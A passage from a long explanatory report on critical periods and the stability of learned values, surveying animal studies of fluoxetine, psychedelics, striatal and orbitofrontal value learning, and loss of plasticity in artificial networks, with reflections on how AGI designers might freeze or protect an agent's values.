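It is not obvious why animals evolved critical periods. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* calls the ecological benefit of the narrow critical period for vision unclear. One common explanation is that early experience is more informative than later experience. Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan have built evolutionary models in which a young organism must divide its time between sampling its environment and growing a body suited to it.

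A simpler calculation shows the main effect. Suppose an animal has to estimate a fixed quantity, such as how dangerous its surroundings are. Its initial uncertainty, measured as a variance, is 1, and it makes one observation a day with noise that also has a variance of 1. After n observations the uncertainty is 1/(n + 1), so the next observation reduces it by

1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

The first observation removes half, the second a sixth, and the tenth less than a hundredth. The animal benefits from each reduction on every remaining day of its life. If it lives for 100 days and keeping the circuit plastic carries a penalty of 0.5 a day in the same units, it does best to stop learning after 12 observations.

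That answer depends on the danger staying fixed. If the danger changes at random, with a variance of 0.01 a day, an animal that stopped learning after 12 observations would be about as uncertain on day 100 as it was at birth. One that kept learning would have an uncertainty of about 0.1. It therefore makes sense to stop learning early about facts that hardly change within a lifetime, such as who one's mother is, and much less sense for facts that change more, such as which places have food.

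The second explanation is that late changes do more damage. Astral Codex Ten compares learning to a search for the highest mountain. A jump of several hundred miles may help at the start, but it is disastrous near the summit of Everest. In a brain, later learning also builds on earlier learning. If the visual cortex changed what its neurons respond to, every region that uses its output would have to adjust.

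In both explanations, the window closes because further learning would use up resources or cause disruption. Some researchers want to limit an AGI's value learning for a different reason, which is that its reward function could keep teaching it the wrong thing. So even if evolution closed some windows on values for good reasons, that would not show that closing them prevents over-updating.

### Early training in artificial networks

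Artificial networks can have critical periods without anyone designing them. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto imitated a cataract by training image classifiers on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network stayed worse at the task no matter how long it then trained on sharp pictures. Turning the early pictures upside down did no lasting harm. They argue that a network forms its strongest connections early in training and hardly changes them later.

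*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same kind of behaviour in a much simpler type of network, whose layers only multiply and add. The length and strength of the effect depended on the network's depth and the structure of its data, and learning from one source of input competed with learning from another.

A small example shows how such competition can produce a critical period. Suppose a network has two eyes that see the same thing, and each eye's signal passes through two weights in a row. The output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, the correct output is 1, and all four weights start at 0.1. If both eyes are open, the two products grow together and settle at 0.5 each. If the second eye is closed during training, the first product grows to 1. When the second eye opens, the error is almost zero, so that eye's weights barely change. If the first eye later fails,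 the second can recover, but it starts slowly because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, which is still only 0.1.

The learning rate in this example never changes, so by the test of giving a learner something new, this is closer to entrenchment than to a window that closes. What the network learned early removed the errors that would have taught it something else.

Something similar can happen to value learning. Reinforcement learning researchers call the tendency of early learning to harm later learning *primacy bias*. An AGI's first rewards might therefore have a lasting influence on its values even if its designers never limit value learning. Designers who wanted to use this effect would need to know when the early period of strong influence ends. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that earlier studies found critical periods early in training but offered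 no systematic way to locate them.

### Losing plasticity by accident

Networks that train for long enough on changing tasks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), which they developed into a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, so this decline, unlike entrenchment, passes the test for reduced plasticity.

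The problem also affects agents that learn value functions. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the deep Q-network and a later version, Rainbow, could both lose the ability to update their weights and learn as they moved from one Atari game to another.

One cause is that individual units can get stuck. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for everything the network encounters, its output is always zero, and so is the error signal that would change its incoming weights. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites competing explanations based on inactive units, the curvature of the loss and unwanted changes in a network's outputs.

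Purely linear networks don't seem to lose plasticity, according to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), even though they do have critical periods. The two phenomena are therefore at least partly separate. Linear networks can only represent linear relationships, so the practical aim is to keep enough nonlinearity to be useful without losing the ability to learn.

An agent that has lost plasticity can look like one whose designers have limited its value learning, since the values of both stop responding to new rewards. But a designer who freezes a critic's readout chooses which weights to freeze and when, and can leave the world model free to learn. Accidental loss of plasticity can affect any part of the network, including the parts that hold knowledge and skill. Nor does it protect what the agent learned before. In the Atari study, a modified type of unit that reduced the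 loss of plasticity did not stop new learning from interfering with old.

It can even disable a value whose weight hasn't changed. The report-writing AGI's readout, for example, has a weight of −100 on the feature for a person under threat. If the unit that computes this feature gets stuck at zero, the weight stays at −100 but multiplies zero, so the agent becomes indifferent to threats against people. A designer who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong. Testing whether the agent can still learn the value of something new would reveal a general loss of plasticity, and staging a threat would reveal this indifference.

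The repairs could also erase a frozen value. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning with *continual backpropagation*, which regularly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random starting weights. Usefulness is measured partly by how active a unit has been. A unit that responds to threats would therefore look useless in an office where nobody makes threats, and resetting it would also set its outgoing weight, the −100, to zero. Designers who wanted both a frozen value and an agent that keeps learning would have to identify that unit and exempt it from the resets.

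## Reopening critical periods with fluoxetine and psychedelics

If molecular brakes close a critical period, a drug that loosens them should restore some of the lost plasticity. Fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, restores plasticity in the vision of adult rodents and can help them lose a fear. Psychedelics such as LSD seem to restore plasticity in the social learning of adult mice. What the animals then learn depends on what they experience while the drug is working.

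### Fluoxetine and the adult visual cortex

In *The antidepressant fluoxetine restores plasticity in the adult visual cortex*, Maya Vetencourt, Sale and colleagues (2008) gave adult rats fluoxetine in their drinking water for four weeks and sewed one eye shut for the last week. The rats' visual cortex shifted its responses towards the open eye, as a young rat's would.

They also treated rats that had grown up with one eye closed and saw poorly through it. They opened the weak eye, closed the good one and continued the drug, and the weak eye recovered. They measured the rats' eyesight by training them to swim towards a striped panel that marked a hidden platform, then making the stripes finer until the rats could no longer tell them from plain grey.

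Fluoxetine let a healthy eye lose influence over the cortex in some rats and a weak eye regain it in others, depending on which eye was open. Eero Castrén, one of the researchers, stresses that rats on the drug saw no better with the weak eye if the good one stayed uncovered, according to Jagiellonian University. *Chronic imaging through “transparent skull” in mice* reports a similar result, using an index that is positive when the eye opposite the imaged hemisphere dominates. The index was 0.16 with fluoxetine alone and fell to −0.05 after that eye had been closed for a week.

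Maya Vetencourt and colleagues found less inhibition in the treated cortex and more *brain-derived neurotrophic factor* (BDNF), a protein that helps connections grow and strengthen. Fluoxetine did not work when they infused the cortex with diazepam, a benzodiazepine that opens the window early in young mice. Apparently, inhibition has to reach a certain level before the window can open, but in adults it is strong enough to help keep the window shut.

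Fluoxetine also restored this plasticity in adult mice in *Fluoxetine increases plasticity and modulates the proteomic profile* (Ruiz-Perera, Muniz and colleagues, 2015), but it doesn't always work. Mice that grow up in large, stimulating cages keep their visual plasticity as adults and lose it after moving to standard cages. In *Environmental enrichment accelerates ocular dominance plasticity in mouse visual cortex*, a running wheel prevented this loss, but three weeks of fluoxetine did not. *Chronic Fluoxetine Treatment Suppresses Plasticity (Long-Term Potentiation)* reports that long treatment suppressed the strengthening of connections in the auditory cortex, so fluoxetine doesn't restore youthful plasticity throughout the brain.

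### Erasing a fear

In 2011 Nina Karpova, Castrén and colleagues taught mice to fear a tone and then gave them extinction training in a different cage, as Scientific American describes. *Serotonergic Modulation of Conditioned Fear* reports that in adult mice that had also received long-term fluoxetine, the fear did not return with time or in a different setting. Neither the drug nor the training had this lasting effect on its own.

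The update rule w ← w + αδφ(s) gives a simple picture of why it mattered to combine fluoxetine with tones that weren't followed by shocks. Suppose fluoxetine raises α for the tone from 0.01 to 0.3. If the mouse never hears the tone, it has no error to learn from, and the tone's value stays at −1 whatever α is. After ten tones without shocks, the value is about −0.03 with the drug and −0.90 without it. If those ten tones had been followed by shocks, the treated mouse would have stayed as frightened as before.

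Besides the difference in speed, fluoxetine seems to let the training change the old fear itself, as training does in young animals, instead of adding a separate lesson. The treated mice's perineuronal nets were in a more juvenile state, which fits the earlier evidence that these nets protect fear memories.

Drugs can apparently work after an animal has learned the fear, unlike the enzyme that breaks down those nets. In *The Combination of Long-term Ketamine and Extinction Training Contributes to Fear Erasure*, mice received shocks, then fluoxetine or two weeks of ketamine, an anaesthetic with psychedelic effects, and then extinction training. A week later, their fear had returned less than that of untreated mice. A short course of ketamine didn't help. Removing protection after a value has formed puts that value at risk, whether it was a useless fear or a useful one.

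But the evidence in rodents is mixed. Psychiatric News' *What Is the Link Between SSRIs and Fear Extinction?* describes a rat study in which antidepressants in the same class as fluoxetine had the opposite effect on extinction.

### Trials in people with a weak eye

The rat results suggested a treatment for adults with amblyopia, a weakness in one eye that dates from childhood. Doctors measure sharpness of vision in logMAR units, where normal vision is about 0, higher scores are worse, and each line on a standard eye chart is worth 0.1.

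*Treatment strategies for amblyopia in adults* describes two trials in which fluoxetine helped. In one, patients patched the good eye for three months, and those on fluoxetine improved by 0.20, compared with 0.08 on placebo. In the other, patients aged 10 to 40 also improved more on the drug.

Huttunen, Palva and colleagues (2018), in *Fluoxetine does not enhance the effect of perceptual learning on visual function*, found no benefit from the drug. In a double-blind trial, they randomly assigned 42 adults to 20 mg of fluoxetine a day or a placebo for ten weeks. All of them patched the good eye and played computer games designed to exercise the weak one, for about three and a half hours a week. Vision improved by 0.167 in the fluoxetine group and by 0.194 in the placebo group. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an advantage of 0.057 for fluoxetine, about half a line on the chart,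 which conflicts with the 0.12 advantage in the earlier trial.

Both groups kept most of their gains for twelve weeks after treatment ended. These adults improved without a drug to reopen a critical period, although patients and researchers have often thought of adult amblyopia as untreatable. The trial can't show whether the games, the patch or practice with the eye chart was responsible, because every participant had all three.

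*Binocular Vision Anomalies* cites a review of four randomised trials of fluoxetine or the related drug citalopram, which found an average improvement in visual acuity of 0.09. That is less than one line on an eye chart and may make little difference to patients. In *Fluoxetine Does Not Enhance Visual Perceptual Learning*, twenty healthy adults took fluoxetine or placebo for 19 days and practised judging the direction of movement on the last five. The drug did not make them learn faster or improve more.

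Several differences could explain the gap between rats and people. The rats had one eyelid sewn shut in infancy, whereas 37 of Huttunen and colleagues' 42 patients had amblyopia only because their eyes focused differently. The rats' good eye also stayed shut day and night, a much stronger experience than wearing a patch and playing some games. If the drug only permits learning, weak training would produce a weak result, but the trials did not test this by varying the training.

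### MDMA and company

In their 2019 study, Nardou and colleagues also tried to restore the social reward learning that adult mice had lost. They used the same test, which measures whether mice come to prefer the bedding they shared with their cage mates.

Researchers injected mice with a single dose of MDMA (ecstasy) at 96 days old, near the end of the critical period, and began the test two days later. The 11 mice given MDMA came to prefer the social bedding, while the 13 given salt water did not. The effect appeared within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. Cocaine didn't reopen the critical period, and MDMA didn't make the mice learn a stronger preference for a place where they had received cocaine.

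The setting also mattered, because MDMA had no effect on later social learning if the mice were alone when they received it. All the mice later had the same day of company and day of isolation, so the difference came from their surroundings while the drug was acting. Experience determined what the reopened circuit learned in the fluoxetine experiments, and here it also seems to have determined whether the circuit reopened.

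As before, the bedding test can't show whether the mice learned faster from company or enjoyed it more, or whether an old preference became easier to remove.

### Four more drugs

MDMA makes people feel friendly, which might explain its effect on social learning. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) therefore tested four drugs that don't share this quality: psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms), LSD, ketamine and ibogaine (a plant drug whose effects can last for days). Male mice received one injection at 96 days old. Some began the bedding test 48 hours later, and others one to four weeks later. Each mouse took the test only once.

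| Drug | Mice tested at 48 hours | Latest test with a learned preference | First later test without one | Duration of effects in people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketamine | 18 | 48 hours | 1 week | 0.5–2 hours |
| Psilocybin | 15 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| MDMA (from 2019) | 11 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| LSD | 9 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 8–10 hours |
| Ibogaine | 12 | 4 weeks | None by 4 weeks | 36–72 hours |

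All four new drugs reopened the critical period. Two groups given salt water, of 17 and 14 mice, learned no preference. Like MDMA, the psychedelics did not change learning about cocaine.

Nardou and colleagues describe how long the window stays open as proportional to how long the drug's effects last in people. The drugs rank in the same order on both measures, but testing five drugs at intervals of a week or more isn't enough to establish a proportion. Ibogaine's window was still open when they stopped measuring. Increasing the dose of LSD fiftyfold did not make the window last longer.

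The measurements are also noisy. To define "open" and "closed", Nardou and colleagues fitted a curve to their 2019 data on age and social learning, which explained only 11% of the variation between mice. Each group had 9 to 23 mice. A group counted as "closed" when its preference was no longer statistically reliable, which could happen in a small group even if some of the effect remained. Gül Dölen's laboratory ran both the 2019 and 2023 studies, so the second extends the first but is not an independent check on it.

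### How the drugs might release the brake

The 2019 experiments identified most of the steps by which MDMA reopens the critical period. The drug acts on the serotonin transporter, a protein that normally clears away the chemical messenger serotonin. This appears to trigger the release of oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens through a serotonin receptor called 5-HT4. Oxytocin then regains the ability it had in youth to weaken certain connections there. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented the reopening, and stimulating the oxytocin fibres with light for 30 minutes reopened the critical period without any drug.

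Other psychedelics reopen the critical period through different initial mechanisms. In the 2023 study, Nardou and colleagues gave some mice ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, the main target of LSD and psilocybin. Ketanserin prevented LSD and psilocybin from reopening the critical period, but MDMA and ketamine still worked. In mice without the signalling protein beta-arrestin-2, LSD and MDMA failed, while ketamine and ibogaine still worked.

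Since the drugs shared no single starting point, the researchers looked for a later step they had in common. They found 65 genes in the nucleus accumbens whose activity differed between when the window was open and when it was closed. Many of these genes help build or remodel the *extracellular matrix*, the mesh of molecules between cells that includes perineuronal nets. They propose that psychedelics cause some of the matrix to break down, allowing connections to change again.

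This proposal is less secure than the behavioural results. It relies on three samples per condition, and about six or seven of the 65 genes are expected to be false positives. In the open state, a gene for a matrix component was also more active, and a gene for an enzyme that cuts the matrix was less active. Breakdown alone would suggest the opposite, and Nardou and colleagues interpret the pattern as a response that would help restore the tissue. They did not test the proposal by preventing the matrix from breaking down.

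Castrén's group proposes a different common step, the TrkB receptor, through which BDNF acts on neurons. In 2021 Plinio Casarotto, Castrén and colleagues argued that antidepressants, including fluoxetine, bind directly to the part of TrkB that spans the cell membrane. Moliner, Girych and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics promote plasticity by directly binding to BDNF receptor TrkB*, extended the claim to LSD and psilocin, which the body makes from psilocybin. On this account, the drugs make TrkB respond more strongly to BDNF that is already present. Since active connections release BDNF, this would explain why the drugs need experience to have an effect. *Small-Molecule Trk Agonists* cites supporting experiments in which the effects disappeared when researchers replaced the membrane-spanning part of TrkB with that of a related receptor.

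Researchers disagree about whether psychedelics bind to TrkB and whether they also need the serotonin 2A receptor. *Mechanisms of Psychedelic Metaplasticity* (Anchesi, Argento et al., 2026) describes the conflicting results. Moliner and colleagues blocked the receptor and found that psychedelics still promoted plasticity. But when another group removed the receptor from part of the frontal cortex in mice, psilocybin no longer had its lasting effects. Anchesi and colleagues hypothesize that the receptor may need to be present even if the drug doesn't need to activate it. This would not explain the social learning results, because ketanserin prevented the effects of LSD and psilocybin by blocking the receptor, not removing it. Social learning and the growth of neurons may depend on different pathways.

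Direct tests of binding also conflict. A broad screen of psychedelics found no strong interaction with TrkB, although its method may have missed the proposed site. In *MM120 (Lysergide) May Enhance Neuroplasticity by Post-Dose Upregulation of TrkB*, Smagin and Tripp (2026) report that LSD and fluoxetine partially activated the human receptor in cells, but psilocin did not. Psilocin also made BDNF less effective, the opposite of what Castrén's group proposes. Smagin and Tripp work for MindMed, a company developing LSD as a medicine, and own shares in it.

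Adult mice regained social learning within six hours of one injection of MDMA. That is very little time to build a new circuit, so the adult brain had probably kept the ability and was suppressing it. The closest equivalent in an artificial agent is a rule that keeps α low as long as certain conditions hold, which is weaker than permanently setting α to zero. Designers would have to protect those conditions as well as the values, because anything that raised α, including an attempt to correct the agent, would let the agent's next experiences change its values.

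### Values and beliefs in people after psychedelics

If psychedelics reopen a similar window in people, a person's values should be easier to change for a while after a dose. Several studies have found lasting changes in attitudes. In a 2006 study, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave psilocybin to 36 adults who had never taken a hallucinogen. Two months later, the volunteers credited it with lasting improvements in their attitudes and behaviour, and people who knew them reported similar changes. All of the volunteers regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities, so they may have been unusually ready to find the experience meaningful.

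In 2018 Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported that seven patients with depression felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian views a week after psilocybin treatment. Seven healthy people who received no treatment did not change on either measure. The groups were small and there was no placebo, so the change could have come from the patients' recovery, the attention they received or their hopes for the treatment.

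In a much larger study published in 2021, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people online before and after they took a psychedelic. On average, people moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, and the shift lasted at least six months. Data from a controlled trial suggested a similar shift. In this report's terms, much of this is a change in the world model, and it doesn't show that people came to want different things.

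Most participants in this research chose to take a psychedelic, often because they hoped it would change them. A placebo does little to control for this, because people can usually tell whether they have taken the drug. In a 2023 trial of MDMA with therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, more than 90% of patients on MDMA and about 75% of those on placebo correctly guessed which they had received.

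These studies also measure how far attitudes moved, while the mouse experiments measured how readily an animal learns. An intense day can change someone's mind at an ordinary learning rate because it is so surprising. To show that the drug had reopened a critical period, researchers would need to give people the same new experience some days after the drug or a convincing placebo, and compare how much they learned from it.

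The mouse result on setting has already influenced thinking about treatment. BrainFacts' *Psychedelics Can Reopen Periods of Heightened Brain Plasticity* suggests that which critical period a drug reopens may depend on where a person takes it, so a stroke patient relearning to walk might combine MDMA with physical therapy. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* connects the isolated mice with laboratory studies in which people took MDMA alone and showed none of its usual social effects. In Timmermann and colleagues' study, the shift in beliefs depended partly on how impressionable people were beforehand and how emotionally in tune they felt with others during the experience. A reopened critical period would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary persuasion among people who had gathered expecting to be changed.

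## How far adult mammals keep revising what they value

Adult mammals revise their values throughout life, but they change some within minutes and keep others for years. Some preferences reverse immediately, before the animal has had a chance to learn. Adults can also acquire new values without a drug to reopen a critical period. For example, adult mice learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine.

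### Dopamine and the timing of learning

The update rule w ← w + αδφ(s) changes a weight only if its feature is present when the prediction error arrives. Synapses in the striatum seem to follow a similar rule, except that the error can arrive slightly late. Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*. Spines are the bumps that many synapses sit on, and they usually grow as the synapse strengthens. The researchers released the chemical messenger glutamate at single spines to imitate a signal from another neuron, and separately used light to make nearby fibres release dopamine.

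The review *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes an experiment in which Yagishita and colleagues found that spines grew only if a burst of dopamine started between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the first of ten glutamate pulses. The ten pulses took about a second, so this window closed about a second after the last one. Three electrical spikes in the receiving neuron immediately followed each pulse. The dopamine burst lasted about a third of a second and came before, during or after this sequence, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure 15 times.

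The timing depends on a molecule called cyclic AMP, which activates an enzyme involved in the growth. In the thin outer branches of these neurons, other enzymes break cyclic AMP down so fast that enough of it builds up only when dopamine follows glutamate within the window. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, describe this effect in striatal neurons with D1 dopamine receptors and call it *reinforcement plasticity*.

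In effect, α is above zero for a second or two after a connection has been active and zero the rest of the time. By the time the woman on Mill Street bites into her bun, the connections that were active when she turned the corner can no longer strengthen. They can strengthen on later visits, once reaching the counter produces its own prediction error. The window limits which connections an event can change, but not how far a value can move over a lifetime.

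### A fast store and a slow store in the monkey brain

The clearest evidence that a brain keeps lasting values separate from quickly changing ones comes from the caudate nucleus of monkeys. The caudate is a long, curved part of the striatum, with a head at the front and a tail at the back. Kim and Hikosaka (2013), in *Distinct basal ganglia circuits controlling behaviors guided by flexible and stable values*, recorded single neurons in the head and tail while monkeys looked at abstract patterns. Some patterns kept changing in value, and others had the same value for as long as the monkey knew them.

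A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail* (2014), describes the two tasks in full. In the flexible task, one of two patterns appeared on each trial and the monkey had to look at it. One pattern brought a drink and the other nothing. After 30 to 40 trials, the patterns swapped outcomes without warning.

In the stable task, patterns came in sets of eight, of which four always brought a drink and four never did. The monkey saw each pattern 20 times in a daily session, and the same sets came back over days or months. By the end of the 2014 study, three adult monkeys had learned 272, 456 and 608 patterns this way. The researchers tested the neurons more than a day after the last session. The monkey stared at a central spot while patterns appeared beside the spot, and drinks came regardless of which patterns it saw, so any difference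 in a neuron's response had to come from memory.

The 2014 study shows an example neuron from each region. The neuron in the head fired more for whichever pattern was currently bringing the drink, and hardly responded to the patterns with long-standing values. The reversals did not affect the firing of the neuron in the tail, which fired more for patterns that had always brought a drink than for patterns that never had.

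Kim and Hikosaka also silenced each region in turn. With the head silenced, monkeys had trouble choosing the better pattern when they had only recent rewards to guide them, but still chose well among patterns with long-standing values. With the tail silenced, they had the opposite problem.

Neurons in the tail's circuit take about five days to change their response to a pattern, then keep the new response for more than 100 days, even if the monkey never sees the pattern in that time. The head and tail both influence where the monkey looks through the same midbrain structure, but their signals reach it largely through separate neurons, and the tail's signal arrives sooner. In the 2014 study, the researchers injected dyes that travel backwards along nerve fibres and found that the head and tail receive dopamine from two largely separate groups of neurons. They did not measure whether the two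 groups fire differently, so the different speeds of learning could also come from differences between the head and tail themselves.

This is the closest known biological case of separate fast and slow value stores. The same animal keeps two estimates of an object's value, in different tissue and with different sources of dopamine, and can lose either without losing the other. In the models of synapses with hidden states, by contrast, the fast and slow parts belong to the same synapse.

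A difference in learning rate would explain part of the pattern. Suppose the head learns with α = 0.3 and the tail with α = 0.01, a drink is worth 1, and all values start at zero. In the flexible task, the monkey sees each pattern about 17 times before the values swap. After many reversals, the learned values of the rewarded and unrewarded patterns differ by almost 1 in the head at the end of a block, but by less than 0.1 in the tail, because the tail has averaged over the swaps. In the stable task, the difference in the tail reaches 0.63 after five days, or 100 views of each pattern.

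But the fast store would also learn the stable patterns within a single session. Since the head neuron hardly responded to them a day or more later, either the head must forget what it learned or something must stop it from using it. The review *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory* reports that the rear regions of the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, hold long-term value memories and the front regions do not. An engineer copying this arrangement would need to make the fast store forget, in addition to building a slow store that lasts.

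It is debatable whether the caudate tail holds values or habits. Yamamoto, Kim and Hikosaka (2013), in *Reward Value-Contingent Changes of Visual Responses in the Primate Caudate Tail*, connect its activity with a skill, the automatic habit of looking at good objects. Amita, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Optogenetic manipulation of a value-coding pathway from the primate caudate tail*, found that using light to activate the tail's connections to the next structure in the circuit made it easier for monkeys to shift their gaze. But the tail neurons distinguish good from bad patterns even when the monkey only has to keep still. In reinforcement learning terms, the tail might be a slow critic, a slow actor or a mixture, and if designers froze only the critic, a slow actor could still change.

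Long-lasting memories of value also exist outside the tail. *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations of the value of previously rewarded objects* reports that the ventral striatum, where a common hypothesis places the critic, still distinguished good objects from bad ones several days after learning, in both people and monkeys. The more similar the region's responses to different good objects became during learning, the more strongly people and monkeys kept seeking those objects out of habit.

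A slow store of this kind filters out rewards that come and go. Like a slow critic, it would still learn a constant flaw in the reward function, just as the tail learns the patterns that always bring a drink.

### Learning from reward without changing connections

An animal can also revise an estimate without changing the strength of its synapses. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region just above the eyes where many neurons respond to how much reward an animal expects. On each trial, mice chose to lick a left or right spout. One spout was more likely to be loaded with water (for example, a probability of 0.6 versus 0.1), and the probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal.

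Within a session, the mice shifted towards whichever spout had recently given a reward. Over weeks of sessions, they got better at doing so. Researchers call this slower improvement *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

To find out which kind of learning needs new or stronger synapses, Hattori and colleagues gave some mice a light-activated molecule that blocks CaMKII, an enzyme neurons use to strengthen synapses. The molecule doesn't change synapses that are already strong. In five mice, the researchers switched it on in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, through 30 sessions. For the first five days, these mice did as well as five untreated littermates. After that they fell behind, and their choices depended less on recent rewards.

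The researchers trained another five mice to expert level, then blocked plasticity on alternate days. This had no detectable effect on how the mice followed the changing odds. When the researchers instead silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13% of trials, expert mice largely stopped using recent rewards on those trials and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. They mostly recovered on the next trial. So the trained mice needed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to track which spout was better, but they did not need to strengthen synapses there in the usual way. Forms of plasticity that don't depend on CaMKII may still have helped, as Hattori and colleagues acknowledge, and five mice are too few to exclude a small effect.

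The researchers compared the mice with an artificial network whose units feed back into one another, so that its activity carries information from one trial to the next. During training, they updated its weights only at the end of each 500-trial session. After training, with every weight fixed, the network still changed its choices within a session as the odds changed. It had learned to keep a running estimate of each spout's value in its activity.

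Freezing a critic's weights may therefore not be enough to keep its values from changing. If a network has already learned how to learn from reward, setting the learning rate α to zero stops it from getting better at this, but it can still revise which options it prefers through changes in its activity. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights can take in a new fact during a conversation. To hold a value constant in such a network, designers would also have to control what its activity can represent, and they could not check this by comparing its weights before and after.

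### Values that guide learning

The orbitofrontal cortex may matter more for learning values than for acting on them. These are hard to tell apart in most experiments, because the animal learns about the same options it chooses between. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated them with a two-step task. A rat first chose one of two ports to poke its nose into. Its choice opened a particular one of two outcome ports 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time. The rat had to enter whichever outcome port opened. One outcome port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time.

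The rats learned the values of the outcome ports but chose only between the first two ports, whose values they calculated from what they knew of the task. Suppose the left outcome port gives a reward 80% of the time and the right one 20%. Of the first two ports, the one that leads to the left outcome port 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32. Earlier work had shown that rats plan this way to solve the task, and adding simpler learning strategies did not improve Miller and colleagues' model of their behaviour.

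The researchers recorded 477 neurons or small clusters of neurons in six rats. When the rat reached an outcome port, 36% of them responded according to that port's value. At most 7% reflected the difference in value between the two ports the rat was choosing from, and at most 13% reflected the value of the one it chose.

Silencing the region in nine rats supported the same conclusion. When the researchers silenced it while the rat was at the outcome port, the rat planned less well on its next choice. Silencing it later, between the end of the drink and the next choice, had no detectable effect. After silencing at the port, the outcome the rat had just experienced influenced its next choice as much as usual, but the outcomes of the two trials before that had less influence.

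The update rule predicts that pattern if the old estimate is missing. Suppose a port's value is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.5, and the rat now gets nothing there. The new value should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. If the learning process can't access the 0.8 and uses a neutral 0.5 instead, the new value is 0.25. The latest outcome still has its full weight, but what the rat had learned before is lost. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the expected value and that some other part of the brain does the updating. The orbitofrontal cortex would then resemble a critic that helps to compute δ but does not select actions.

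Other evidence conflicts with this. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes the rival theory, in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the values of options so that the animal can choose between them. In studies of mice and monkeys choosing between different amounts of differently flavoured drinks, disrupting the region on some trials disrupted choices on those trials. Hattori and colleagues' mice also relied less on recent rewards when the region was silenced only in the moments before a choice. But silencing it did not disrupt choices in rats choosing between flavours.

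Species may differ, or the region may help update an animal's plans whenever the task requires it, which could be before a choice in one experiment and after an outcome in another. In primates, neighbouring tissue may do some of this updating. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* identifies an area at the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex as the place where a reward is credited to the choice that caused it. Monkeys with damage there tend to repeat whatever they did while rewards were plentiful, even if it had nothing to do with the rewards.

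This flexibility declines with age, though not in every animal. Experimenters measure it with *reversal learning*, in which a cue that predicted something good starts to predict something bad, and vice versa. In 2006 Geoffrey Schoenbaum, Michela Gallagher and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of old rats as they learned which odours led to a pleasant drink. In young rats and in old rats that still learned reversals well, many neurons that had responded more to one odour responded more to the other after a reversal. In old rats that were slow to reverse, the neurons kept responding more to the original odour. The recordings can't show whether this caused the slow learning, but they suggest that an old animal can become stuck with an outdated estimate even though nothing has marked that estimate as worth keeping.

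### A change of value without any learning

Sometimes an animal reverses a strong preference before it has any new experience of the thing it prefers. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, taught rats that a metal lever, which slid out of the wall with a sound, meant a squirt of water into the mouth that was about three times as salty as the sea, which rats find disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall meant sugar water, and a third meant nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, some of them pressing themselves against the far wall.

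After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that make the body act as if it were short of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats had only ever found the salty water disgusting, but they went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and chewed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the blank lever did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or fonder of levers.

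Later that day the researchers gave the rats the strong salt water again, and they licked their lips and paws as they would for something sweet. A few days later, once their sodium levels were back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the salt water since.

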